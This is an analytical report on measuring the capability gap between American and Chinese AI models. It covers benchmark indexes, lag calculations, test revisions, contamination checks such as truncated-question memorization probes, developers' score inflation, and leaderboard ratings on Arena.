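where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. D is the capability at which a model would score 50%. scaling01 gives an example from Anthropic's own version of the index, which puts the difficulty of GPQA-Diamond at slightly below 130. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model with about that capability, scored 50.4%.

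The slope is how quickly scores rise as capability rises. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, raising a model's capability from 150 to 158 raises its predicted score from 50% to 69%. If the slope is 0.3, the same improvement raises the score to 92%. The steeper benchmark separates models near its difficulty very well, but almost all much weaker models score near 0% and almost all much stronger ones score near 100%.

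Epoch AI fits all of these numbers together, so new results can change the scores of old models. In one fit, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 152.9. In a later fit, they scored 153.7 and 150.9, which reversed their order. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 9.4 points to 7.0.

Artificial Analysis instead uses a weighted average, with weights that its staff choose. GPQA-Diamond had a weight of 6% in the June version, so the six-point difference CAISI found on it between GPT-5.5 and V4 would have made a difference of about a third of a point on the index. scaling01 objects to choosing weights by hand and to ignoring how difficult and informative each test is. The ECI reduces this problem but can't remove it, because someone still decides which benchmarks to run, and a skill that no benchmark covers has no effect on the score.

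### From points to months

Turning a score gap into a time lag requires past scores. CAISI placed V4 level with GPT-5, which was eight months old, so the American frontier had gained roughly 460 points in that time, or about 57 a month.

Sampling error, the luck of which tasks are in the test, is too small to explain why one estimate is eight months and another is three. CAISI's margin of error is about 28 points for each model, which is equivalent to half a month. For the difference between two models, the margin is about 40 points, or 0.7 of a month.

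The choice of tests can change how large the gap appears. V4 looked level with the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but it scored 199 points lower on CAISI's tests. That gap is about five times the margin of error for a difference between two scores.

Converting at a fixed 57 points a month also wrongly assumes that the frontier advances at a steady speed. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026 at four months and the average gap at 8 ECI points, which it compared to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the same 8 points can correspond to four months or to more than eight.

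The likely reason is that American progress came in a burst. The best American score on the ECI was about 150 in August 2025 and had hardly moved by mid-November. It then climbed to 157.7 by early March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. A Chinese model 7 points behind in early March was less than four months behind, because American models had gained those points since mid-November.

The blogger thezvi made the same point in *On Kimi K3*, estimating that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. That was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". If the leading models improve faster, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows.

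### Seven answers for one model

The lags so far have been backward-looking, counted back to an earlier American model. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current best. It is less certain because it is a forecast.

Even the backward-looking lag can be measured in several ways, because a new Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In an adjacent-model bracket, the analyst finds the American frontier models that scored just below and just above the Chinese one, and reports how long ago each came out. Another method is to fit a smooth trend line to each country's best models and measure the time between the lines.

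scaling01 calculated all of these for Kimi K3. The index from Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3 a score of 57, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). This put it between Claude Opus 4.8, with 56, and Claude Fable 5, with 60. Anthropic had released them 49 and 37 days before Kimi K3, so the bracket was 1.2 to 1.6 months. Kimi K3 was about a quarter of the way from the lower score to the higher one, which gives a single estimate of about 1.5 months.

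On the ECI, scaling01 put Kimi K3 at 155.5, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI had released those models in early February and early March, so the lag measured this way is much longer.

| Method | Months, on the Artificial Analysis index | Months, on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest American models above and below | 1.2 to 1.6 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Single estimate between those two models | 1.5 | 5.3 |
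| Distance between trend lines | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking, to Claude Mythos Preview | not calculated | 11 |

Changing the method adds about a month. Changing the index adds three or four, probably because the two indexes test different things. Artificial Analysis gave most of the weight to agent tasks and coding, where Kimi K3 was strong. The ECI score included FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 was far behind on the hardest tier. The Decoder reported scores of about 39% against nearly 90%, a fourteenfold difference in odds.

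scaling01 prefers trend lines, because they depend less on who happened to release a model last week. They are a description of each country's record, though, and Kimi K3 was better than the Chinese record would have predicted. scaling01 acknowledges that a trend line would conceal a real change of pace. Someone who wants to know about Kimi K3 itself should probably use the bracket, and someone planning policy for the next year should probably use the trend.

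The ECI figures are also less precise than they look. scaling01, who is pseudonymous, calculated Kimi K3's score before Epoch AI published one, using Epoch AI's first results and results from Moonshot, which had chosen its own benchmarks. Others can repeat the calculation, so the pseudonym matters less than it would for an unexplained estimate. But the 90% interval ran from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's published scores, the low end is about level with GPT-5.2, which was seven months old when Kimi K3 came out, and the high end with GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old.

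The uncertainty in the score does matter here, because it widens the ECI range from 4.4–5.3 months to about 3–7 months. Even the low end of that range is above the 1.2–1.6 months from the other index.

An earlier estimate by scaling01 shows how much a small difference in score can change the lag. Before Epoch AI's results appeared, scaling01 converted Kimi K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index into an estimated ECI score of 158.3, which would have put Kimi K3 level with GPT-5.5. The direct calculation gave a score less than 3 points lower, which nearly doubled the lag.

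The 11-month estimate needs the most careful reading. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line until it reached Mythos Preview's ECI score of 161, which was converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. The line reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after the model was announced in April 2026 but less than eight months after Kimi K3's release in July. Counting from February, when Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview, would add about six weeks. Uncertainty in the Chinese trend gives a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Using Moonshot's or Z.ai's trend alone lowers the central estimate to just under nine months.

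The forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one because the Chinese line rises more slowly than the American one on this index. It would be the shorter of the two if China were improving faster than the US.

### When the evaluator changes the test

In mid-July, Kimi K3 was only 3 points behind Claude Fable 5 in a comparison of six laboratories by Artificial Analysis (2026). In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to scores that Tom's Hardware reported.

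Some of the increase came from new American models. By 6 August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was leading with a score of 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), doubling the gap to about 6 points. Artificial Analysis had also replaced some of the AI models that grade answers, but this moved most scores by less than a point.

Artificial Analysis's method notes list nine versions of its index during 2026. Of the nine tests in the July version, only AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge and made-up answers, was still there in November in nearly the same form. Three others remained in new versions, and Artificial Analysis had replaced the other five. The July and November scores therefore come from largely different tests.

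Comparing the same two models before and after the exam is revised separates the effect of the new exam from the effect of new models. Artificial Analysis published enough scores to do this for three pairs of models. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the April scores. For August, Willison (2026) noted the score of an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Artificial Analysis calls V4 Pro 0813.

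| Models | Before the revision | After the revision | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | 60 and 54 (April) | 55 and 43 (June) | 6 to 12 |
| GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60 and 52 (April) | 55 and 44 (June) | 8 to 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 63 and 53 (August) | 51 and 36 (September) | 10 to 15 |

The gap grew for every pair, although the models had not changed. It doubled for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. Small models lost even more. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which can run on a good personal computer, scored 52 in August and 20 in November.

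This doesn't prove that the revisions were unfair to China. When an evaluator replaces saturated tests with harder ones, models that had similar scores often move apart, because the old tests didn't show the difference between them. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had delayed changes to keep the index stable during a busy summer of releases, then made them because the best models were advancing so quickly. It also wanted more tests that developers couldn't train on. It raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% before September to 45% by the end of that month's changes.

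The evidence is mixed on whether private tests exposed weaknesses in the Chinese models. Two of the private tests added to the index in September were AA-Briefcase, which involves long office projects, and AutomationBench-AA, which involves routine work across business software. In July, Kimi K3 had already come second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase and first on AutomationBench-AA.

Other changes did count against Kimi K3. GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, made up 20% of the index in July, and Kimi K3 did better on it than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis cut the test's weight to 10% in September and removed it in October. AA-Omniscience gained weight, and Kimi K3 was weak on part of it, with a hallucination rate of 51%, up from 39% for Kimi K2.6.

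Nobody can say exactly how much of the increase from 3 points to 18 came from the revisions, because the published scores don't include Fable 5.2 on the July tests. After the September revisions, Kimi K3 still scored at least 42 and Fable 5 scored 50, so the gap between them, which was 3 points in July, was at most 8. The rest of the increase came from newer American models and October's overhaul, in unknown proportions.

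A fair comparison over time would need Artificial Analysis to run old models on the new tests, which takes time. Raschka (2026) keeps a gallery of model designs that shows scores from two versions of the index separately, because a difference between them may come from the tests. On 2 November, 87 of the gallery's models had a page on the Artificial Analysis website, but only 15 had a total score on the new version.

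### Is the gap widening?

CAISI's chart in May showed a steeper trend line for American models than for Chinese ones, while the chart from Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap. The AI news site The Decoder suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI clearly has an institutional interest, but the two charts could differ even without bias.

The two figures measure different things on different scales. CAISI's scale has no upper limit, while the Artificial Analysis index stops at 100. A leader near the top of a limited scale has less room to improve its score, so a follower can seem to catch up even if the real gap hasn't narrowed. scaling01 tested this explanation by converting the Artificial Analysis scores to a scale without limits. Moonshot and Z.ai still had periods of faster progress than the American laboratories, so the limit can't fully explain the difference.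 The choice of the two fastest Chinese laboratories, or the tests themselves, probably matter more.

The chart with the constant gap also used the version of the index from before June. Six weeks later, the revision had widened the gap between some of the models on the chart. The old chart isn't enough to tell whether redrawing all of it with the new tests would have shown a larger but still constant gap, or one that grew over time.

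CAISI's straight lines run through only a few leading models, so one new model can tilt them a good deal. CAISI also says the American lead tends to be about eight months, which sounds more like a steady lag than a growing one. Both descriptions could be right, because a lag that stays the same in months can grow in points. If American progress went from 40 points a month to 60, a constant eight-month lag would grow from 320 points to 480.

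Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check, because a single fit of the ECI covers a year of models from both countries. The table shows the gap on the day a new model took the Chinese lead, which is usually when the gap is smallest.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | o3, 147.3 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated), 142.2 | 5.1 |
| 25 July 2025 | Grok 4, 147.4 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 145.8 | 1.6 |
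| 1 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 7.0 |
| 27 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | 6.0 |
| 20 April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 6.1 |

The gap almost quadrupled between July 2025 and April 2026, but it rose by only one point if measured from May 2025 and fell slightly if measured from December. Kimi K3's estimated score of 155.5 in July 2026, against 160 for Fable 5, would reduce the gap to about 4.5, although that figure comes from scaling01's calculation and not from the same fit. The uncertainty is also larger than most of these changes. The interval for Kimi K2.6 alone runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

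The national trend also depends heavily on Anthropic, the main reason the American lead was growing. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year, Z.ai 16, and OpenAI and Moonshot about 14 each. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rate falls to 18, only slightly faster than Z.ai's. On these estimates, OpenAI was improving slightly more slowly than Z.ai, so a slower year at Anthropic could reverse the trend.

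The gap may therefore be widening steadily, but this isn't established. In the ECI scores, it seems instead to grow and shrink with each release, though it has been somewhat larger since late 2025 than it was in the middle of that year. The jump to 18 points in November may be the start of a trend, but it reflects both a strong American release and a new set of tests, so it isn't yet evidence of one.

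## Have the models already seen the test questions?

Evaluators keep replacing their tests partly because models may have learned the answers to the old ones. This can happen when a model's training data contains test questions or answers, which is called contamination. A model trained on them may still be good at the subject, but its score no longer shows how good.

Contamination matters for a comparison between countries only if it raises one side's scores more than the other's. Researchers have found that models from both countries can reproduce test questions from memory.

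### How questions get into the training data

Much contamination is probably accidental. Developers train models on huge amounts of text and code from the web. Benchmark authors publish their questions so that others can use them, and people copy the questions into code repositories, papers and forums, often with worked solutions. A filter can remove exact copies, but it easily misses translated or reworded questions. Some benchmark authors add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that helps developers find and remove the test files. This works only if the copies still contain the string and developers search for it.

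A developer could also train on a test deliberately. Outsiders would find this hard to prove, because the model would behave just like one that had picked up the same questions by accident.

Developers can easily raise their scores on public benchmarks by training models in practice environments that closely mimic the tasks, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. This isn't contamination, because the model never sees the real questions. It is closer to working through past exam papers, and the skill it teaches is real but may be narrow. In their own tests, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, yet they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

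A sudden improvement on one test is therefore hard to interpret. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on the model, reports a score of 74.2% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, up from 54.4% for its predecessor and just above Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The model gained only one point on GPQA-Diamond, the science test. DeepSeek may have made the model much better at programming, trained it on tasks very similar to those in DeepSWE, or both.

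### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

The best-documented Chinese case involves Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Several groups found that Qwen2.5 models got better at MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, even when the rewards were random. Meta's Llama models, from the United States, hardly benefited from the same training.

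Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, considered two explanations. Qwen might be so good at mathematics that even useless training brought out its ability, or it might have memorized the test, so that any training helped it recall the answers. They checked for memorization by cutting questions short:

1. Remove the last part of each problem, for example the final 40%.
2. Give the model the fragment and let it continue.
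3. Count how often it writes the missing words exactly, and how often it reaches the correct answer.
4. Repeat with a different model and with newer questions, because anyone can guess some endings.

One problem is "For how many positive integers n > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B only the words up to "is". It completed the question word for word, worked through it and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, generated a different question.

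The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the missing 40% of a problem.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is very hard to explain without memorization, since Qwen was given only part of each problem.

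The Llama column is needed because some endings are predictable, so a few exact matches would be little evidence that a model had seen the questions. When the researchers removed only the last 20% of each problem, Llama completed 17.8% of the problems in MATH-500 and 10% of those in AIME 2025.

The table also compares old questions with new ones, which is another way to detect contamination. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math in September 2024, between the 2024 and 2025 contests of AIME, an annual American school competition. The model reproduced the endings of six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. Many evaluators compare ordinary scores on old and new questions, but scores can also drop because the new questions are harder. Counting recited endings largely avoids this problem. The model recited almost nothing from Minerva Math, a public test that is also older than the model, so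 old public tests aren't always contaminated.

Wu and colleagues wrote a program that makes up arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers, so that no model could have seen the questions. They repeated the reinforcement learning on problems of five and ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and reversed rewards quickly ruined it. This supports the memorization explanation, because a model that was just very good at mathematics should have benefited from random rewards on these problems too.

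The same experiment suggested that Qwen was better at mathematics than Llama. After training with correct rewards, Qwen did better than the best of 16 attempts it made before that training, but Llama did not. So evidence that a model has already seen test questions doesn't show that its real ability is low.

Evaluators can also rewrite a question so that the answer changes. In the example above, n has to divide the exponent, 24, and seven numbers greater than 1 do so. If the evaluator changes 2²⁴ to 2³⁶, the correct answer becomes 8, but a model that recalls the old answer instead of working out the new one may still give 7. The evaluator does this for many questions and compares how far each model's score falls. The new versions have to be about as difficult as the originals, or scores will fall even for models that haven't seen the originals.

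These methods are all better at proving contamination than ruling it out. A model trained on reworded test questions might answer the originals correctly without being able to reproduce their wording. If a model trained on thousands of similar problems instead, it should pass every check, because the test itself was not in its training data.

### OpenAI and SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing bugs in published software, has the same weakness as MATH-500. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source projects, and the human programmers' fixes are on the web. OpenAI helped create the test in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tasks and contamination as the reasons.

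OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct repairs. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that were not in the task description, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, they checked for features that were not in the description.

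These faults make contamination easier to notice. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of Django, the software used in the task.

OpenAI then looked for contamination in three American models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For every task, it gave GPT-5 the description and the official repair, and had it question each of the three for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 adjusted its approach along the way to draw out details the model could only have learned in training. A separate AI judge rated how much each model revealed, and another check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much itself.

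All three models had memorized parts of the test. GPT-5.2 produced the exact repair for one task from a short hint. Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word and named the file it came from. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the description and the repair, including line numbers.

OpenAI showed contamination in all three models, but did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized or how many points this added to its score. It also tested no Chinese models, so we can't tell from its results whether contamination on this benchmark makes the American lead look larger or smaller.

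According to the audit, about 82 of the 500 tasks had serious faults, so a model that hasn't memorized the test should struggle to get much above 84%. In July, CAISI measured 87% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 90% for Mythos Preview. These scores don't prove memorization, because CAISI used 489 tasks and describes its score as the share of test cases passed, which gives credit for partial success. But they are a reason to be cautious about the 12-point American lead over GLM-5.2 on this benchmark.

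OpenAI recommended replacing the test with SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorization. By August, Cloutier and colleagues were also calling SWE-bench Pro problematic.

It is encouraging that scientists in both countries have already used this sort of evidence against models from their own side. The team that found the problem with Qwen worked mainly at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and in the SWE-bench case OpenAI began with its own model.

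### Two months behind or eight?

The suspicion of contamination matters most to the size of the gap for DeepSeek V4. CAISI estimates that V4 is two months behind based on DeepSeek's published scores, but eight months behind based on CAISI's own tests.

But DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives scores for V4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 21 benchmarks, and V4 scores lower on 13 of them, mostly by small margins. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, interpreted the report as an admission that V4 was comparable to models about six months old. The disagreement over the lag is therefore smaller than CAISI's comparison suggests.

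The conflict between the scores is still real, and CAISI's results show where it comes from.

| CAISI benchmark | Access | In DeepSeek's results? | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | No | 97% | 92% | −5 |
| FrontierScience | Public | No | 74% | 72% | −2 |
| SMT 2025 | Public | No | 96% | 94% | −2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Public | No | 96% | 95% | −1 |
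| GPQA-Diamond | Public | Yes | 90% | 91% | 1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Public | Yes | 74% | 79% | 5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | No | 32% | 46% | 14 |
| PortBench (software) | Held out | No | 44% | 60% | 16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | No | 46% | 63% | 17 |

V4 averages 87.8% on the first six tests, slightly higher than Opus 4.6's 87.2%. It trails overall only because of its scores on the other three. Two of those are the held-out tests, so contamination is an obvious possible explanation.

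V4 was only 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software test but 16 points behind on the private one, PortBench. This pattern isn't unique to Chinese models. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 73% on the public test and 41% on PortBench, almost exactly the same as V4. Both models may have done better on the public test because they remembered some of it, or PortBench may simply be harder for weaker models.

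The cyber result is also hard to attribute to V4's training data. CTF-Archive is public, so V4 may have seen the questions, but that could only have raised its score. CAISI still estimated that V4 was 14 points behind.

Selective reporting explains part of the contrast. DeepSeek published no results in cyber security or abstract reasoning, the two subjects where V4 was weakest. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how developers commonly emphasize tests that suit their models. Moonshot also chose its own benchmarks for Kimi K3. But DeepSeek also left out FrontierScience and three mathematics tests on which V4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6, and it may never have run them.

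Test settings also affect scores. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 on SWE-Bench Verified and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. CAISI's scores were lower for both, by about 7 points for V4 but only 2 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek ran V4 in its own scaffold with up to 500 steps, while CAISI used a general scaffold with a fixed budget. V4 may have been better suited to DeepSeek's scaffold.

DeepSeek's own private test is perhaps the most useful evidence. Its engineers contributed about 200 coding tasks from their daily work, and DeepSeek kept 30 for the evaluation. V4 solved 67% of them. Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older, solved 70%, or 73% with extra reasoning. With only 30 tasks, a 3-point difference is a single task. Still, a Chinese developer's private test also made V4 look further behind than the public tests did.

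Uneven ability probably explains most of the difference between the two sets of results, and DeepSeek's choice of tests made this harder to see. Contamination may have widened the difference, but nobody has shown that it did. CAISI did not report checking V4 for memorized questions, although it had the model's weights and could have tested it with truncated questions, as Wu and colleagues did.

Three further experiments would help separate the explanations:

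| Experiment | Leaked questions | Narrow training | Selective reporting of an uneven model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions in the style of tests DeepSeek reported | V4 falls behind | V4 keeps up | V4 keeps up |
| The same skills in an unfamiliar kind of task | V4 falls behind | V4 falls behind | V4 keeps up |
| Subjects DeepSeek left out | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | V4 falls behind |

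American models would have to take the new tests too, since their scores on the old ones may also depend on memory.

CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it can't have chosen them because V4 did badly on them. But the tests could still favour American models in general. An evaluator who knew that earlier Chinese models were weak in cyber security could decide in advance to make it a fifth of the total. CAISI has an ordinary reason to include cyber security, which is part of its job, but a Chinese laboratory would probably choose something else.

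### More private and public tests

A comparison of two models can't show whether private tests generally widen the gap. Håvard Tveit Ihle estimated that open models lag further behind closed ones on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, the analysis behind those estimates, used 17 benchmarks. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same thresholds 4.3 months later. Restricting the open models to Chinese ones made little difference to the recent results.

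The analysis suggests that the developers of open models fail to filter some test questions out of their training data, train towards public tests, or both. That is plausible, but the private tests also cover different subjects from the public ones. All three reasoning benchmarks, where the gap was largest, were private. Several public benchmarks also relied on scores from the developers themselves.

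Private tests also leak, and the known leaks help American companies. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, and evaluators have sent ARC-AGI questions over the internet to closed models, whose developers could in principle record them. Both leaks would make the gap between American and Chinese models on private tests look too large. Some evaluators also run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up at the hosting company can lower a model's score.

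### Do Chinese developers exaggerate more?

If Chinese developers inflated their published scores more than American ones, anyone relying on those scores would underestimate the gap. Sam Donahue, a fellow in the SPAR research fellowship programme, looked for such a difference in *Close, But How Close?* (2026). The project collected 194 pairs of scores, each comparing a developer's result with an independent evaluator's for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6).

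The difference between the two countries was not significant (p = 0.29). If developers in both countries exaggerated equally, chance would produce a difference at least this large 29% of the time. *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) reports a lower p-value, 0.13, from a test that compares ranks, but that is also too high to show a national difference.

They don't show that the countries are the same, either. The interval around the average implies that individual pairs vary by about 11 points. If half the pairs came from each country, a comparison would miss a real difference of 3 points about half the time. Some estimates of the entire gap are no larger than that. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because several pairs can come from the same model.

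A 5-point excess doesn't necessarily indicate dishonesty. Developers know which prompts and settings suit their models, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that choices at every stage of testing make any two scores hard to compare. Z.ai's template for mathematics problems is one such choice.

The sample has other weaknesses, many of which SPAR discloses. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that an AI model matched the names of models and benchmarks across three databases, and that only 15 benchmarks had enough overlapping results. Models with both kinds of score may not be typical. The project's own audit found 27 problems in the method, including arbitrary rules for outliers and a bias towards reasoning models. The same page describes a pair that differs by 0.2 points as typical of the average, which can't be right if the average is 5.0. If such pairs are common, a minority with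 large differences must account for much of the excess.

Epoch AI found much less exaggeration when it compared developers' scores with its own for eight models on GPQA-Diamond. None of the differences was statistically significant. DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1, and Epoch AI measured 71.7%. Alibaba reported 71.1% for Qwen 3, and Epoch AI measured 70.7%. The five American models' published scores were 0.5 to 2.8 points above Epoch AI's. The sample is too small to rank the countries by honesty. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, which leaves less room for different settings than a long software task.

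More importantly, neither comparison can detect contamination. The independent evaluator usually asks the same public questions as the developer, so a model that has memorized the answers gets a high score from both. SPAR says this about its own sample. Likewise, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score for V4, but that doesn't show whether V4 had memorized the answers.

### Secret tests and trust

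Keeping a test secret is the simplest protection against contamination, but it prevents the other side from inspecting the test. Inspection can catch faults that expert review misses. OpenAI found in an audit that SWE-bench Verified rejected some correct work, even though three experts had reviewed each task. Outsiders could have found this too, because the tasks were public. Nobody outside CAISI can check whether PortBench has the same fault.

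A faulty private test may not favour either country, but it could do so by accident, for example if the people writing it tried out draft tasks on American models and kept the ones that seemed to work. A Chinese scientist can't tell whether that happened.

CAISI can answer suspicions of a political agenda, like The Decoder's, by pointing to its procedures. It settled on its tests in advance, ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores. These are good precautions, but outsiders can't verify that CAISI settled on the tests in advance. In May, CAISI said it planned to publish an in-depth description of PortBench. Its July report on GLM-5.2 still described the test in only two sentences.

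CAISI's overall result depends heavily on the private tests. Without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5's average lead over V4 falls from 14 points to 9, and Opus 4.6's falls from about 5 points to 1.4. A critic who rejects every private test would still have to accept that GPT-5.5 is better than V4, because of its large lead on the public cyber test, but could reasonably say that V4 is about level with Opus 4.6.

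CAISI's test questions are also less secret from American companies than from Chinese ones. Z.ai and DeepSeek never see the questions, because CAISI runs their models itself, but it sends questions to American companies to test theirs. The American companies may have promised not to keep the questions, and CAISI describes PortBench as uncontaminated, but a Chinese laboratory can't check this.

An evaluator could keep a test secret until it has been used once, then publish everything so that the other side can look for faults before accepting the result. A cryptographic fingerprint of the test, published beforehand, would prove that nobody had changed the questions in between. Each round would need a new test, though, and good tasks are expensive. OpenAI needed several rounds of expert review just to find the faults in one existing test.

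The random arithmetic problems that Wu and colleagues used avoid the conflict. Anyone can inspect the program that writes the questions, and the questions can't be memorized in advance because they don't exist until the program runs. Scientists from both countries could check the program together, wait until the models are final and then generate the questions. This works when a computer can both write the problem and check the answer. It's much harder for long software projects, where the measured gap is among the largest.

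## Can leaderboards and published scores be gamed?

Leaderboards based on votes are partly protected against leaked answers because visitors keep asking new questions. But a developer can still raise its ranking without building a more capable model, by choosing which version to submit or by training the model to please voters. Developers also choose which of their own test results to publish. Companies in both countries do this, and the best-documented case involving a leaderboard is American.

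### How votes become ratings

Arena's visitors vote on pairs of anonymous answers and can also declare a tie. Arena can't just count wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. The method gives each competitor a strength, written π, and predicts that

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

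A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose A beats B in three votes out of four, and B beats C in two votes out of three. Then A is three times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C. That makes A six times as strong as C, so A should win six out of seven votes between them, even if voters have never compared the two.

Arena converts strengths into ratings like those in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model with a lead of d points wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Ignoring ties, a model with a 25-point lead wins about 54% of comparisons, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

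Small leads take many votes to establish. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current set of rules, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears in the ranking. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating still has a standard deviation of about 11 points from chance alone, so two new models 25 points apart could easily be equally good.

### Publishing the best of many versions

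*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a Canadian company with its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study because one of those models seemed to appear less often than its competitors.

They also collected 5,800 comparisons from the website in early 2025 and looked for unreleased models. Meta was testing 27 versions in private and Google was testing 10. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. Developers saw the private results and did not have to publish them.

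Choosing the best result inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests 27 identical versions, and chance gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, which is typical after about 1,200 votes. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings is two standard deviations above the true value, so the developer publishes a rating about 20 points too high.

| Equally good versions tested | Average excess in the best rating, in points |
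|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to the real leaderboard. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena, then called LMArena, disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can pick the higher-scoring copy benefits from noise.

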